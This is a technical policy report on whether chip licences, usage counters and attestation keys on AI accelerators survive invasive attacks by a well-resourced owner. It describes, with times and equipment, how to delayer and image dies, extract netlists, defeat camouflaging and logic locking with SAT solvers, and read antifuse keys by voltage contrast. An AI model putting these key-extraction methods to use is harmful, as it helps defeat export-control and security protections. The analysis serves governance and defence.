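# Invasive physical attacks on chip licences, usage counters and other logic-only governance features

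## How chip licences and counters work, and what their owner can attack

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones since October 2022, but it has little control over a chip that has already left the country. A smuggler can get past the export checks with a shell company, which takes a few thousand dollars and some hours or days to set up, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Several researchers have therefore proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip. A circuit would count how much work the chip does, or stop the chip from working unless its owner supplies a valid licence.

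The simplest form of this idea is a logic-only feature, a governance function that designers build from standard circuits on the chip, with no new packaging, sensors or process steps. Such a feature is cheap to add, but it doesn't make the chip any harder to open, and it restrains the chip's own owner. An owner with a good laboratory can open the package, photograph the circuits, read stored keys and alter the wiring. How well a licence or counter holds up against such an owner depends on what those attacks cost, both for one chip and for ten thousand.

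### The chip as a physical object

The die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, is about the size of a large postage stamp in a data-centre accelerator. Its transistors lie in a thin layer at one surface. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses that figure to work out how much room governance circuits would take. More than a dozen layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation, lie over the transistors. The wiring is very fine near the transistors and coarser towards the top, and a hard protective coating, the passivation, covers it all. Engineers call this side of the die the frontside. The other side, the backside, is bare silicon, far thicker than the circuit it supports.

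The die sits face down in the package. Thousands of small solder bumps connect its top wiring to the base, and stacks of memory chips sit beside it on a shared slab of silicon. The heat sink presses against the die's backside. Removing the heat sink exposes blank silicon, with the transistors beneath it and the wiring beneath them. Reaching the wiring from the frontside requires taking the die off its mount, which usually leaves the chip unusable, so an attacker who wants it to keep running goes in through the backside.

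### A licence, step by step

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows unless it holds a current signed licence. The chip checks the licence itself and needs no connection to the regulator, so its owner can fetch the licence by any route, even email. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware.

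The regulator issues a small file, signed with a private key, that contains one chip's device ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles granted. Clock cycles are the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second, near the top speed of current accelerators.

When the chip starts, its root of trust, the small part that holds keys and checks firmware, confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware. All the chip's other security claims depend on this part. The firmware then looks for a licence and checks that its device ID matches the chip's, its number is higher than any the chip has used before, its allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for instance) and its signature is genuine. It checks the signature with a copy of the regulator's public key. If the licence passes,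 the chip records its number, adds its cycles to an allowance and works normally while the allowance counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence. If it finds none, it does no computing. Cutting the power forfeits any remaining allowance, because the design has no safe place to keep a changing balance while the chip is off.

One variant needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and the regulator signs a reply to that request. An old reply fails because it was signed for a different number. The owner has to exchange messages with the regulator at every start, so this variant is much less suited to offline use.

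The main version relies on three features that Petrie describes as relatively common. Firmware verification keeps the owner from loading software without the licence check. Rollback protection keeps out older firmware that the manufacturer signed before the check existed. Secure non-volatile memory preserves the record of used licences when the power is cut. Petrie's evidence that the H100 has all three is a short passage in an NVIDIA product brief, which lists code authentication and rollback protection. The memory is inferred from the rollback protection, which has to store a minimum version number somewhere. Outsiders do not know how much of that memory is free for licences. On this basis, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and granted that physical attacks would still work on the result.

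### Counters, keys and attestations

A monotonic counter is a stored number that can only go up. The licence scheme needs one because ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite. An owner could copy the memory's contents, use a licence, and then restore the old contents so that the chip accepts the same licence again. A signature on the stored record does not prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

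Chips can get a true one-way counter from fuses, tiny links that an electric current permanently alters. Each used fuse adds one to the count, and no command can restore it. Petrie suggests using spare fuses and supposes that a chip may have tens or hundreds left. With a hundred fuses and one used per licence, a chip with a five-year life needs licences of about 18 days each. In practice they will need to be longer, because every power cut discards a licence and so wastes a fuse. Longer licences use fewer fuses, but a regulator who wants to cut off an owner has to wait longer for the existing licence to expire.

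Rollback protection uses the same kind of counter for firmware versions. The count rises only when the owner installs an update, so if the manufacturer signs a release with a serious flaw, a chip whose counter still permits that release can run it indefinitely.

The keys in the scheme need different kinds of protection. A private key makes signatures, and the matching public key can only check them. The regulator's public key is stored in every chip, and anyone may read it. But the chip must stop its owner from replacing that key with his own public key, because he could then sign his own licences. If the design used one shared secret to make and check signatures, an attacker who read it out of a single chip could write licences for every chip.

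Attestation does put a secret on the chip. An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and state, such as its firmware version and the licences it has used, which the chip signs with its private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of its chips' matching public keys. A regulator could ask for an attestation before issuing more licences, which would expose an owner who was stockpiling them. But anyone who extracts the private key can use an ordinary computer to sign any statement in that chip's name.

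The table draws on the attacks that Petrie lists and adds the theft of the attestation key.

| Part of the scheme | What has to hold | What the owner gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Only firmware with the manufacturer's signature runs | Firmware with no licence check |
| Version counter | It never goes down | Old signed firmware from before the check |
| Record of used licences | It never goes down | Endless use of one licence |
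| Device ID | It is unique and fixed | One licence for many chips |
| Regulator's public key | Nobody can replace it | Home-made licences |
| Usage meter and halt signal | The count is right and the halt arrives | Unlimited running time |
| Device's private key | Nobody can read it | False attestations |

The private key is the only secret, and everything else depends on circuits and stored values staying as the manufacturer left them. Even a chip that hid its key perfectly would fail if its owner could change a wire. Some attacks need no laboratory. For example, someone who stole the regulator's signing key could license every chip in the world. To spread that risk, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group.

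### Why designers like logic, and what exists in late 2026

Firmware licensing uses circuits already on the chip. A more involved approach is to build the licence check and the usage counter as dedicated circuits. Designers can write these in the same hardware description language as the rest of the chip, test them with the same tools and include them in the same set of masks. The work fits a normal design cycle, and neither the factory nor the packaging firm has to change its process. Physical protection takes longer to develop. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) judges that moderate effort could probably supply the functions missing from current chips, but names hardware security as the main technical challenge and estimates that it would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

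No manufacturer appears to sell an AI accelerator that stops working without a licence. The component technologies are already sold, and CNAS notes that some chip firms use operating licences to switch off particular features remotely. Usage counting is less advanced. The H100 already has performance counters for operations and memory traffic, but they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner. In April 2026 Ansari classed purpose-built metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

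NVIDIA does offer Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a software agent on the host computer that sends data about the company's chips to a cloud service and includes integrity checks and attestation. It cannot switch a chip off (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). At the end of November, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out accelerators, to adopt Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips.

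US law does not require a licence check either. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, and the final text was not public. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), states that nothing in it directs the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". An offline licence is such a mechanism, because it hinders a chip's functioning by design. The same version rightly calls for yearly estimates of what it would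 cost to defeat chip security mechanisms at scale. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans to go further in early 2027 with a bill that would make a valid licence a condition of running the chip, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, which cites MIT Technology Review.

### The owner as attacker

Chip makers mostly design commercial security to stop thieves, hackers and dishonest customers. CNAS warns that they do not typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want protection that holds against attackers up to the level of states. A state that has bought its chips lawfully can spend years attacking them and can ruin some in the process. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,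 report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. A buyer who received 1% of those could practise on a few hundred identical chips. Any country with a semiconductor industry also has the instruments an attacker needs, because its failure-analysis laboratories use them to open faulty chips and find out what went wrong.

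Skorobogatov (2005), in *Semi-invasive attacks*, a Cambridge thesis on the security of microcontrollers and smartcards, argued that the high cost of an attack offers some protection. Only a rich laboratory can mount an attack that takes an investment of millions, and such laboratories tend to work with chip manufacturers or governments and to turn away untrustworthy customers. This protection does not apply when the attacker is a government.

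Such a state may want to run its chips without permission, which requires defeating the check on every chip it means to use. O'Gara and colleagues say a frontier developer typically uses more than 100,000 H100s for training. The state may also want to make false attestations, so that a regulator believes the chips are idle, somewhere else, or running approved firmware. This requires private keys or a way to feed the chip false information to sign. Or it may want to learn the design, which can require destroying only a few samples because every chip of a model has the same layout. Knowing the design helps with the other two aims and with copying the chip.

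The demands on an attack also depend on whether the state minds being caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A state that cheats covertly stays inside an agreement and continues to pass inspections, so its tampering must leave no trace and the attestations must keep arriving. A state that has openly broken out of the agreement only needs the chips to run.

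Which physical protection is useful depends on whether the owner cheats covertly or openly. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone opened it, and tamper-responsive hardware acts when someone opens it, for instance by erasing its keys. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, citing the inspections that verify nuclear agreements. That seems sound against covert cheating, provided the inspectors can get access. If the owner breaks out openly, tamper evidence gives a warning at best, and the chips keep running. A logic-only feature has none of these protections, only the ordinary difficulty of working on structures too small for an optical microscope. Other proposals add protection by spreading thousands of small licence checks across the die or by sealing the hardware in an enclosure.

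Skorobogatov's thesis classifies attacks by how far they go into the chip. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed. The attacker might, for example, measure the chip's power draw or briefly disturb its supply voltage. An invasive attack reaches the wiring, so the attacker can map the circuit, probe its wires or change them. Semi-invasive attacks, a class the thesis introduced, open the package but leave the passivation layer intact and make no electrical contact with the wires inside. Skorobogatov considered these the greater threat because they can be cheap and are almost as effective as invasive attacks, and used them to change the state of individual transistors. The chips tested were far simpler and coarser than an accelerator, so the thesis is better evidence of how such attacks work than of what they cost today. The boundary between semi-invasive and invasive attacks also shifts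 a little for a die mounted face down, because light can reach the transistors through the back without passing through the passivation layer.

Petrie's priority is to stop attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. An invasive attack requires delicate hardware work, but performing it on a single sample can reveal a flaw in the start-up code or a weakness in the licence check. The owner may then be able to exploit it on every other chip of the model without opening any of them.

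## Opening the package and imaging the layers to recover the design

An owner usually has to find a licence check before disabling it. Chip makers don't publish the layouts of their accelerators, so a state would have to work backwards from the silicon, which is called hardware reverse engineering. The main product is a netlist, a list of all the logic gates in a circuit and the connections between them. It holds the same information as a circuit diagram, in a form that software can search.

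*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. The table follows the process the survey describes, with the last row adapted for an owner looking for a licence circuit.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Decapsulation | A packaged chip | A bare die |
| Delayering | A bare die | One exposed layer after another |
| Imaging | An exposed layer | Many small, overlapping pictures |
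| Stitching and stacking | The pictures | One map per layer, all lined up |
| Recognition | The maps | Labelled wires and gates |
| Netlist extraction | The labels | A list of gates and connections |
| Analysis | The netlist | The licence circuit and its halt signal |

### Exposing the layers

Decapsulation removes package material to expose the die. Laboratories dissolve most plastic packages with acid and mill off metal lids. An accelerator takes more work, because its face-down die has to come off the solder bumps in one piece. But the die doesn't have to run afterwards, so this is the easiest step in the table, and finer transistors hardly change how hard it is.

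The attacker often starts by cutting straight through one die, destroying it, to find out what each layer is made of and how thick it is. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on rating reverse-engineering attacks, treats these measurements as a precondition for sensible delayering.

Delayering removes the die's layers one at a time so that a microscope can photograph each. Laboratories etch the material away with chemicals, polish it off, or knock atoms out of the surface with ions. A focused ion beam (FIB) instrument images, cuts and deposits material with a fine beam of ions, and can remove layers very precisely over a small area. A plasma FIB draws its ions, commonly xenon, from a plasma and delivers far more of them per second. It can therefore clear a window hundreds of micrometres wide in a reasonable time, but that is still a tiny part of an accelerator.

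The surface has to stay flat as layers are removed, because uneven removal erases part of a layer in some places and leaves residue that obscures the image in others. Keeping it flat is the main difficulty with advanced chips. The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process ("5 nm" names a manufacturing generation, or node, not the size of any feature on the chip). The lowest wiring layers at that node are only tens of nanometres thick, while the die is nearly 30 mm across. Keeping the surface level to within one layer therefore requires an accuracy of about one part in a million, like levelling a kilometre of road to within a millimetre. For someone who needs only a patch 1 mm wide, the required accuracy is about thirty times looser.

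### How long the photographs take

Visible light can't resolve features this small (*Hardware Reverse Engineering*, 2019), so laboratories use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and builds up a picture point by point. Each picture covers a small tile, and the microscope works through a grid of up to 1,000 tiles, according to *CRESS*.

An accelerator needs many more pictures. The H100's die has an area of 814 mm², or 8.14 × 10<sup>14</sup> nm². If pixels are 5 nm wide, each covers 25 nm², so one layer of a die that size comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> pixels. Imaging the layer takes 3.8 days at 100 million pixels a second, and some 330,000 pictures at 100 million pixels each. One layer of a 1 mm² security region comes to 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> pixels, which takes just under seven minutes at the same speed.

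These figures assume a single pass at full speed, with no overlap between tiles and no pauses to move or refocus. If neighbouring tiles share a tenth of their width, the pixel count rises by nearly a quarter. The figures also assume that 5 nm pixels are fine enough. The narrowest wires at this node are around 15 nm across, or three pixels, which leaves little margin for noise. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the time, to 15 days a layer. But the upper layers have much coarser wires and need far fewer pixels.

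The assumed speed falls between those of ordinary microscopes and the best published ones. *Highthroughput SEM via multibeam SEM applications in materials science* describes a microscope that scans with 61 beams at once and reaches 1.2 billion pixels a second, or about 20 million per beam. A single-beam microscope with the same speed per beam would need 19 days to image the layer. ZEISS, the German optics company, sells a 91-beam model that by its own figures covers 1 mm² with 4 nm pixels in less than two minutes. At that speed, it would image the whole die in about 27 hours. ZEISS quotes its top speed for a slice of mouse brain, and chip layers may take longer, but it lists reverse engineering among the instrument's uses. There is little public evidence for that use. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019), a conference summary, reports only that the data processing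 worked in preliminary tests.

Suppose the attacker photographs 30 layers at full resolution, including both the wiring layers and the layers of vias between them, the vertical plugs that connect the wiring. This would take less than four months at the assumed speed, or about five weeks with the ZEISS instrument, and would produce about a petabyte of images at one byte per pixel. A state has the resources to do this, so imaging time gives a licence circuit little protection.

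The attacker may not need the whole die. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* notes that an analyst can pick out a region of interest and ignore the rest. At the assumed speed, a coarse scan of the full die with 50 nm pixels would take under an hour and would be enough to tell large memory blocks from logic. But some wires leave the region. A halt signal, for example, has to reach the circuits it stops, so the attacker may have to follow it through the upper layers.

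### Turning pictures into gates

Software joins the tiles by matching their overlapping edges and then aligns the layers. On a 5 nm-class die, an error of about 30 nm puts a via on the wrong wire. Small errors also add up across hundreds of thousands of tiles, so the better programs adjust the positions of many neighbouring tiles together.

Next, software identifies the gates in the images. Designers build digital circuits from standard cells, which are ready-made gates chosen from a library of perhaps a few hundred types. Some programs compare each patch of the image with reference images, while others find individual transistors and work out which gate they form. Machine learning works well on images similar to its training data, but chips vary so much in materials and appearance that a model trained on one chip often does poorly on another. Once the program has labelled the cells, it traces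 the wires and vias between them to produce the netlist.

Dust, uneven polishing and poor contrast all cause mistakes, and mistakes from each step carry into the next. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the chip and that people will still have to correct the output by hand. Larger designs need more correction. At an average of four transistors per gate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would make 20 billion gates, so an error rate of one in a million would leave 20,000 wrong gates. The same rate would leave about 25 wrong gates in a 1 mm² region, few enough for a small team to track down.

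### A test on four chips

Puschner, Moos and colleagues published the most useful public test of recognition in 2023. They wanted to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip between design and delivery. They photographed the transistor layers of four chips, made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes, from the backside and compared the images with the layout files. Each comparison contained six places where one standard cell had replaced another. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the images with a new method and reports both the original and new results.

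| Node | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

It was unclear whether sharper images would have prevented the three misses at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, combining up to 50 examples to remove noise. They then scored how closely these positions matched in each pair of cells with the same width but different functions, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs at 28 nm matched exactly, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. In all seven pairs, the two cells had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which flips a signal,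 and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

Sharper images of the vias can't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Techniques that show how the silicon is doped might, but using them on a whole die would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will be worse at newer nodes. This is plausible, although they had only one cell library for each node and nothing newer than 28 nm. If an attacker mistakes a buffer for an inverter, the recovered logic is inverted at that point. This is more a nuisance than a barrier, because the attacker also has working chips and can check how the circuit behaves.

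The same imaging lets a buyer check a chip for hidden circuits, such as an undeclared kill switch. The check is quick if the buyer has both the images and the manufacturer's layout. The 28 nm analysis took about a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review. But a foreign buyer is unlikely to have the layout. He can compare several chips with one another, which reveals only a chip that differs from the others, or rebuild the netlist and work out what every part does. Both methods destroy the chips they examine, so he has to trust that the rest are the same.

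Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, a 28 nm version of a simple processor in which just two swapped cells gave every program full privileges. As a remedy, they left nine easily confused cell types out of the design, which increased its area by only 0.013%. A manufacturer that wanted to reassure foreign buyers could leave out the same cell types and show buyers the layout of the licence circuit.

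### Finding the licence circuit

A newly recovered netlist contains only gates and connections, with no names or boundaries between blocks. Analysts first split it into blocks by looking for gates that have many connections with one another and lie close together, as gates in the same block tend to. They group single bits into larger numbers by looking for bits that share control signals. Then they compare each block with known designs or search for structures typical of a particular function.

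A licence circuit contains an allowance counter, a comparison of licence numbers, a signature check and a halt signal. Karadağ and colleagues list published methods that search for counters, arithmetic circuits and some kinds of encryption hardware, and others that find control logic by its feedback loops or by the enable and reset lines it drives. The attacker has to find where the result of the check becomes a signal to stop, but doesn't have to understand the whole accelerator.

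The published methods would work less well on this job than their papers suggest. Almost all of them assume a netlist without errors, which imaging doesn't produce. Several also assume that control logic forms a small, separate group, but in real designs feedback often connects control and data logic into one large group. In the final step, experts still have to work out by hand what the recovered circuit is for. If the licence check is in firmware, as Petrie proposed, the netlist shows only the processor that runs it, so the attacker also has to read the code out of memory.

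### What is public about 5 nm-class dies

Most of the public research concerns old chips. In the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, 40 papers state the process node they dealt with and another 39 don't. Most of those 40 fall between 180 and 28 nm, nodes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four deal with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used in 5 nm-class chips, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that have begun to replace them. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated recovering the full netlist of a 5 nm-class accelerator.

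That is weak evidence of what a state can do, because the equipment costs millions of dollars and practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks, where people have reasons not to publish. It does suggest that a newcomer couldn't simply download the tools. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 published sets of software and data and could reproduce the key results of only seven papers. A state starting from nothing would have to build much of the software itself and practise on simpler chips.

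A chip's owner would have to recover the design only once for each model, because all chips of a model share one layout. The owner can spread the cost over every chip to be unlocked, but would have to repeat some of the work if the manufacturer revised the masks. The layout does not contain information that differs from chip to chip, such as device keys, serial numbers and which fuses are blown.

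Imaging a chip's layers with electrons destroys the chip. Electrons "don't travel far enough into the material" to show buried layers, as the physicist Mirko Holler says in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so the laboratory has to strip off each layer to see the next. A state can accept losing a few dozen chips, but an inspector who wants to return a chip to service after checking it needs another method.

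### X-ray ptychography

X-rays can pass through a whole die, so in principle they can show every layer without removing any. No available X-ray lens is sharp enough for this, but ptychography works without one. The sample moves through the beam in steps so small that neighbouring exposures overlap, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then works out what structure would produce all those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

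The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, used the method to image a commercial chip at a resolution of 15 nm in 2017. In 2024 it reached 4 nm on a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process, which is fine enough to image the wiring of a 5 nm-class die. But the 2024 sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with FIB. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the institute's synchrotron, the ring-shaped machine that produces the X-rays, could in theory cut this to one hour. About 50,000 such samples would fit in 1 mm², and imaging them all at one hour each would take nearly six years.

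Larger pieces take less time to image per unit of area. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* reports that Argonne National Laboratory's synchrotron scanned a 25 by 93 micrometre piece of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours. The first stage of reconstruction took another 362 hours on eight graphics processors, though the paper's method aims to reduce both times. At that scanning rate, 1 mm² would take more than seven months and an 814 mm² die about 500 years.

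Other methods avoid cutting up the chip. Laminography, a variant of tomography for flat objects, doesn't require cutting out a sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm, which is too coarse for the finest wires on an H100. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged a region of a circuit without a synchrotron and without removing the region from the larger chip, but that chip was made with a 130 nm process.

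In this field, "non-destructive" can mean only that a laboratory can repeat the measurement. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) uses the word this way and acknowledges that the chip stops working during preparation. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, look forward to imaging chips as they run, but say that the method still lacks the throughput for large-scale inspection. For now, a state that wants the design would do better to use electron microscopes, and X-rays are more useful for examining a few suspicious spots.

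### Camouflaged cells and logic locking

Designers can try to make the recovered netlist incomplete. Camouflaging deliberately gives gates with different functions the same appearance, as happened unintentionally with the matching cells at 28 nm. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Defense-in-Depth*, give the example of NAND and NOR gates, which look the same once the designer adds dummy contacts that connect nothing. Camouflaged cells take more area and power and run more slowly. According to Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, they are commercially available, but camouflaging alters the manufacturing process, so it isn't a logic-only feature in the usual sense.

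An analyst who finds 100 camouflaged gates with two possible functions each faces 2<sup>100</sup> versions of the circuit, about 10<sup>30</sup>. He can avoid trying them all by using a working chip and a SAT solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for an input for which two of the remaining versions would give different outputs. The analyst gives that input to the chip and discards every version that doesn't match the chip's output, often a large share at once. When the solver can find no more such inputs, all the remaining versions behave identically, and he can use any of them. The attack works best when he can set and read the circuit's internal state through the test circuits that manufacturers build in, so blocking access to those circuits makes it harder.

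Logic locking counts as logic-only because it uses ordinary gates. The designer inserts extra gates controlled by a secret key. A typical one passes a signal correctly if its key bit is right and flips it if the bit is wrong. The manufacturer loads the key after production so the factory can't sell unauthorised working copies. The SAT attack applies to logic locking too, with the key bits as the unknowns.

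Designers responded with locks that let each test rule out very few keys. But a wrong key then corrupts very few outputs, so the chip works almost normally without the right one. Such a lock also contains signals that almost never change, so an attacker can find it by searching the netlist for those signals, then remove it. Knechtel describes further rounds of attack and defence, including attacks that need no working chip.

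Logic locking was meant mainly for a factory that never sees the key. An owner has an easier way to attack it because the chips he buys already hold the key. The key travels from memory along internal wires to registers beside the locked gates, and the netlist shows the attacker which registers to read. Rahman and colleagues argue that an attacker with failure-analysis equipment should be able to read the key electrically or optically. They found no locking technique that withstood both physical and analytical attacks. Dies with the same layout need the same key at the gates, so a key read from one chip reveals what the locked logic does in all of them.

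## Reading stored keys and live signals

A recovered layout shows an attacker where a chip keeps its keys, but not the values that the manufacturer wrote into each chip after production. To learn those values, the attacker can inspect the memory cells of an unpowered chip, or keep the chip running and read the key as it moves along a wire. Inspecting the cells destroys the chip, while reading a live signal may leave it working. However, probing for live signals with needles is much harder on an accelerator than it was on smartcards.

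### Where a chip can keep a key

A key is short, typically 128 or 256 bits, and it has to survive a power cut. An attestation key should also differ from chip to chip, so the manufacturer must be able to write it after making the die. A logic-only feature must also use memory that the standard manufacturing process can produce.

The table draws mostly on *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the American security company IOActive.

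| Memory | What holds a bit | How readable it is on an exposed die | Fit with a logic-only design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The pattern of the layers | Plain in a photograph of the right layer | Good, but every chip holds the same value |
| Metal fuse | A tiny wire, whole or ruptured | The gap shows in an electron microscope | Usually good |
| Silicide fuse | A conducting film, whole or displaced | The missing film shows in an electron microscope | Good |
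| Antifuse | A very thin insulator, whole or punctured | The puncture is too small to see, but its electrical effect shows | Good |
| Flash | Trapped charge | Researchers have read older types with an electron microscope | Poor, because it needs extra process steps |
| Battery-backed SRAM | The state of a powered circuit | Nothing remains once the power fails | The cells fit, but the chip needs a battery |

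Mask ROM offers no secrecy. People who preserve old video games routinely read it by photographing the chip and using free software to turn the photographs into data. Fuses are little better, since a blown link looks different from an intact one.

Flash leaves no such visible mark, but its stored charge affects an electron beam. *CRESS* finds that an ordinary end user could carry out an attack on keys in unprotected non-volatile memory, with no inside information and with equipment that unspecialised laboratories own. The data can also survive severe damage to the device. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) describes recovering the crash record from the EEPROM (a relative of flash) of a severely damaged airbag module. Flash is also difficult to build into a processor (one 90 nm process needed eleven additional masks), so many processors keep their firmware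 in a separate flash chip, which an attacker can unsolder and copy.

Some newer memories store bits magnetically. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) notes that the magnetic layer lies deep in a stack, which makes it hard to probe without damage. An attacker willing to damage the stack could cut through it or remove the layers above the magnetic one.

Designers use battery-backed SRAM for especially sensitive keys because a chip that detects tampering can erase it. Preparing the die for a microscope also cuts the power, which erases the key, but the memory can still be vulnerable while the chip is running. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) describes earlier work that recovered a key from battery-backed memory by measuring small changes in current. An accelerator that uses this memory would also need a battery that lasts for its whole working life,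 including shipping and storage.

Antifuses had a much better reputation. An antifuse begins as an insulator between two conductors, and a high voltage permanently punctures it. Modern versions use the same oxide film that separates a transistor's gate from its channel, so the factory needs no extra steps. The film can be as thin as a nanometre, and a scanning electron microscope can't show the puncture. Synopsys, the American company that designed the memory IOActive attacked, advertised the state of its cells as "virtually impossible to detect". Zonenberg and colleagues found similar claims in academic work, including Skorobogatov's, and knew of a prominent security-testing firm that treated antifuse contents as safe. Despite their results, *CRESS*, published in 2026, still recommends antifuses as tamper-proof memory.

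### IOActive's antifuse readout

The test came out of a public contest. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, sells the RP2350 microcontroller, a simple processor built on a 40 nm process. The chip keeps its security keys in antifuses, and in 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to recover a secret from that memory. Nobody had done so by the deadline, so the company extended it and doubled the prize. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entries succeeded and that each won the full $20,000. Three disturbed the chip as it ran, and IOActive's read the antifuse cells directly.

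IOActive used passive voltage contrast, an established technique for finding faults in chips. The attacker removes the wiring above the memory to expose the cells' contacts, then scans them with a FIB, gently enough to form an image without removing much material. The beam's positive ions charge the contacts and knock electrons loose. At an unprogrammed cell, the charge cannot drain away, so it builds up and pulls electrons back to the contact, which looks dark because few of them reach the detector. At a programmed cell, the charge leaks away through the punctured insulator, so more electrons reach the detector and the contact looks bright.

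The image therefore shows whether current can flow, so the attacker doesn't need to see the puncture. The method should work on more than one product because the two states of a cell must differ electrically for the chip to read them, even if a designer makes them look identical. An electron beam failed on this memory because its negative charge switches off the transistor in each cell, blocking the path the charge would take.

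Zonenberg and colleagues wrote known patterns into test chips and compared them with the images. The bright and dark contacts differed enough for software to read them reliably. The memory has 24 blocks of 4,096 cells, and the team imaged one block in about an hour, not counting preparation. But each contact serves two cells in adjacent rows and looks bright if either or both are programmed. The simple form of the attack therefore can't separate the two cells and recovers only their logical OR.

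How much that hides depends on what is in the neighbouring row. If that row is blank, the OR is the key. Zonenberg and colleagues think this will be common, because the chip sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at once, and a product will often store one key in a page and leave the rest empty. If the neighbouring row holds random data, a dark contact still shows that both bits are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. For a 128-bit key, that reveals about 32 bits. Each of the other 96 is twice as likely to be 1 as 0. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to a random key of about 88 bits, or 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> possibilities, which would take ten million years to try at a trillion a second. The team's white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), suggests that an attacker might guess the remaining bits, but that works only if the neighbouring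 row is mostly blank or its contents are known.

Raspberry Pi wrote in its own summary that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" extraction. The "almost" is fair for a memory full of random data, but it overstates the chip's security when a key is stored next to a blank row.

### What the readout costs

The white paper estimates that a skilled attacker needs one to two weeks to work out the method on blank or self-programmed chips, and then one to two days for each target chip. The later conference paper reports a day of preparation and a few hours on the FIB. Matching contacts to bits took two test chips and about three days, and an attacker has to do it only once for each memory design.

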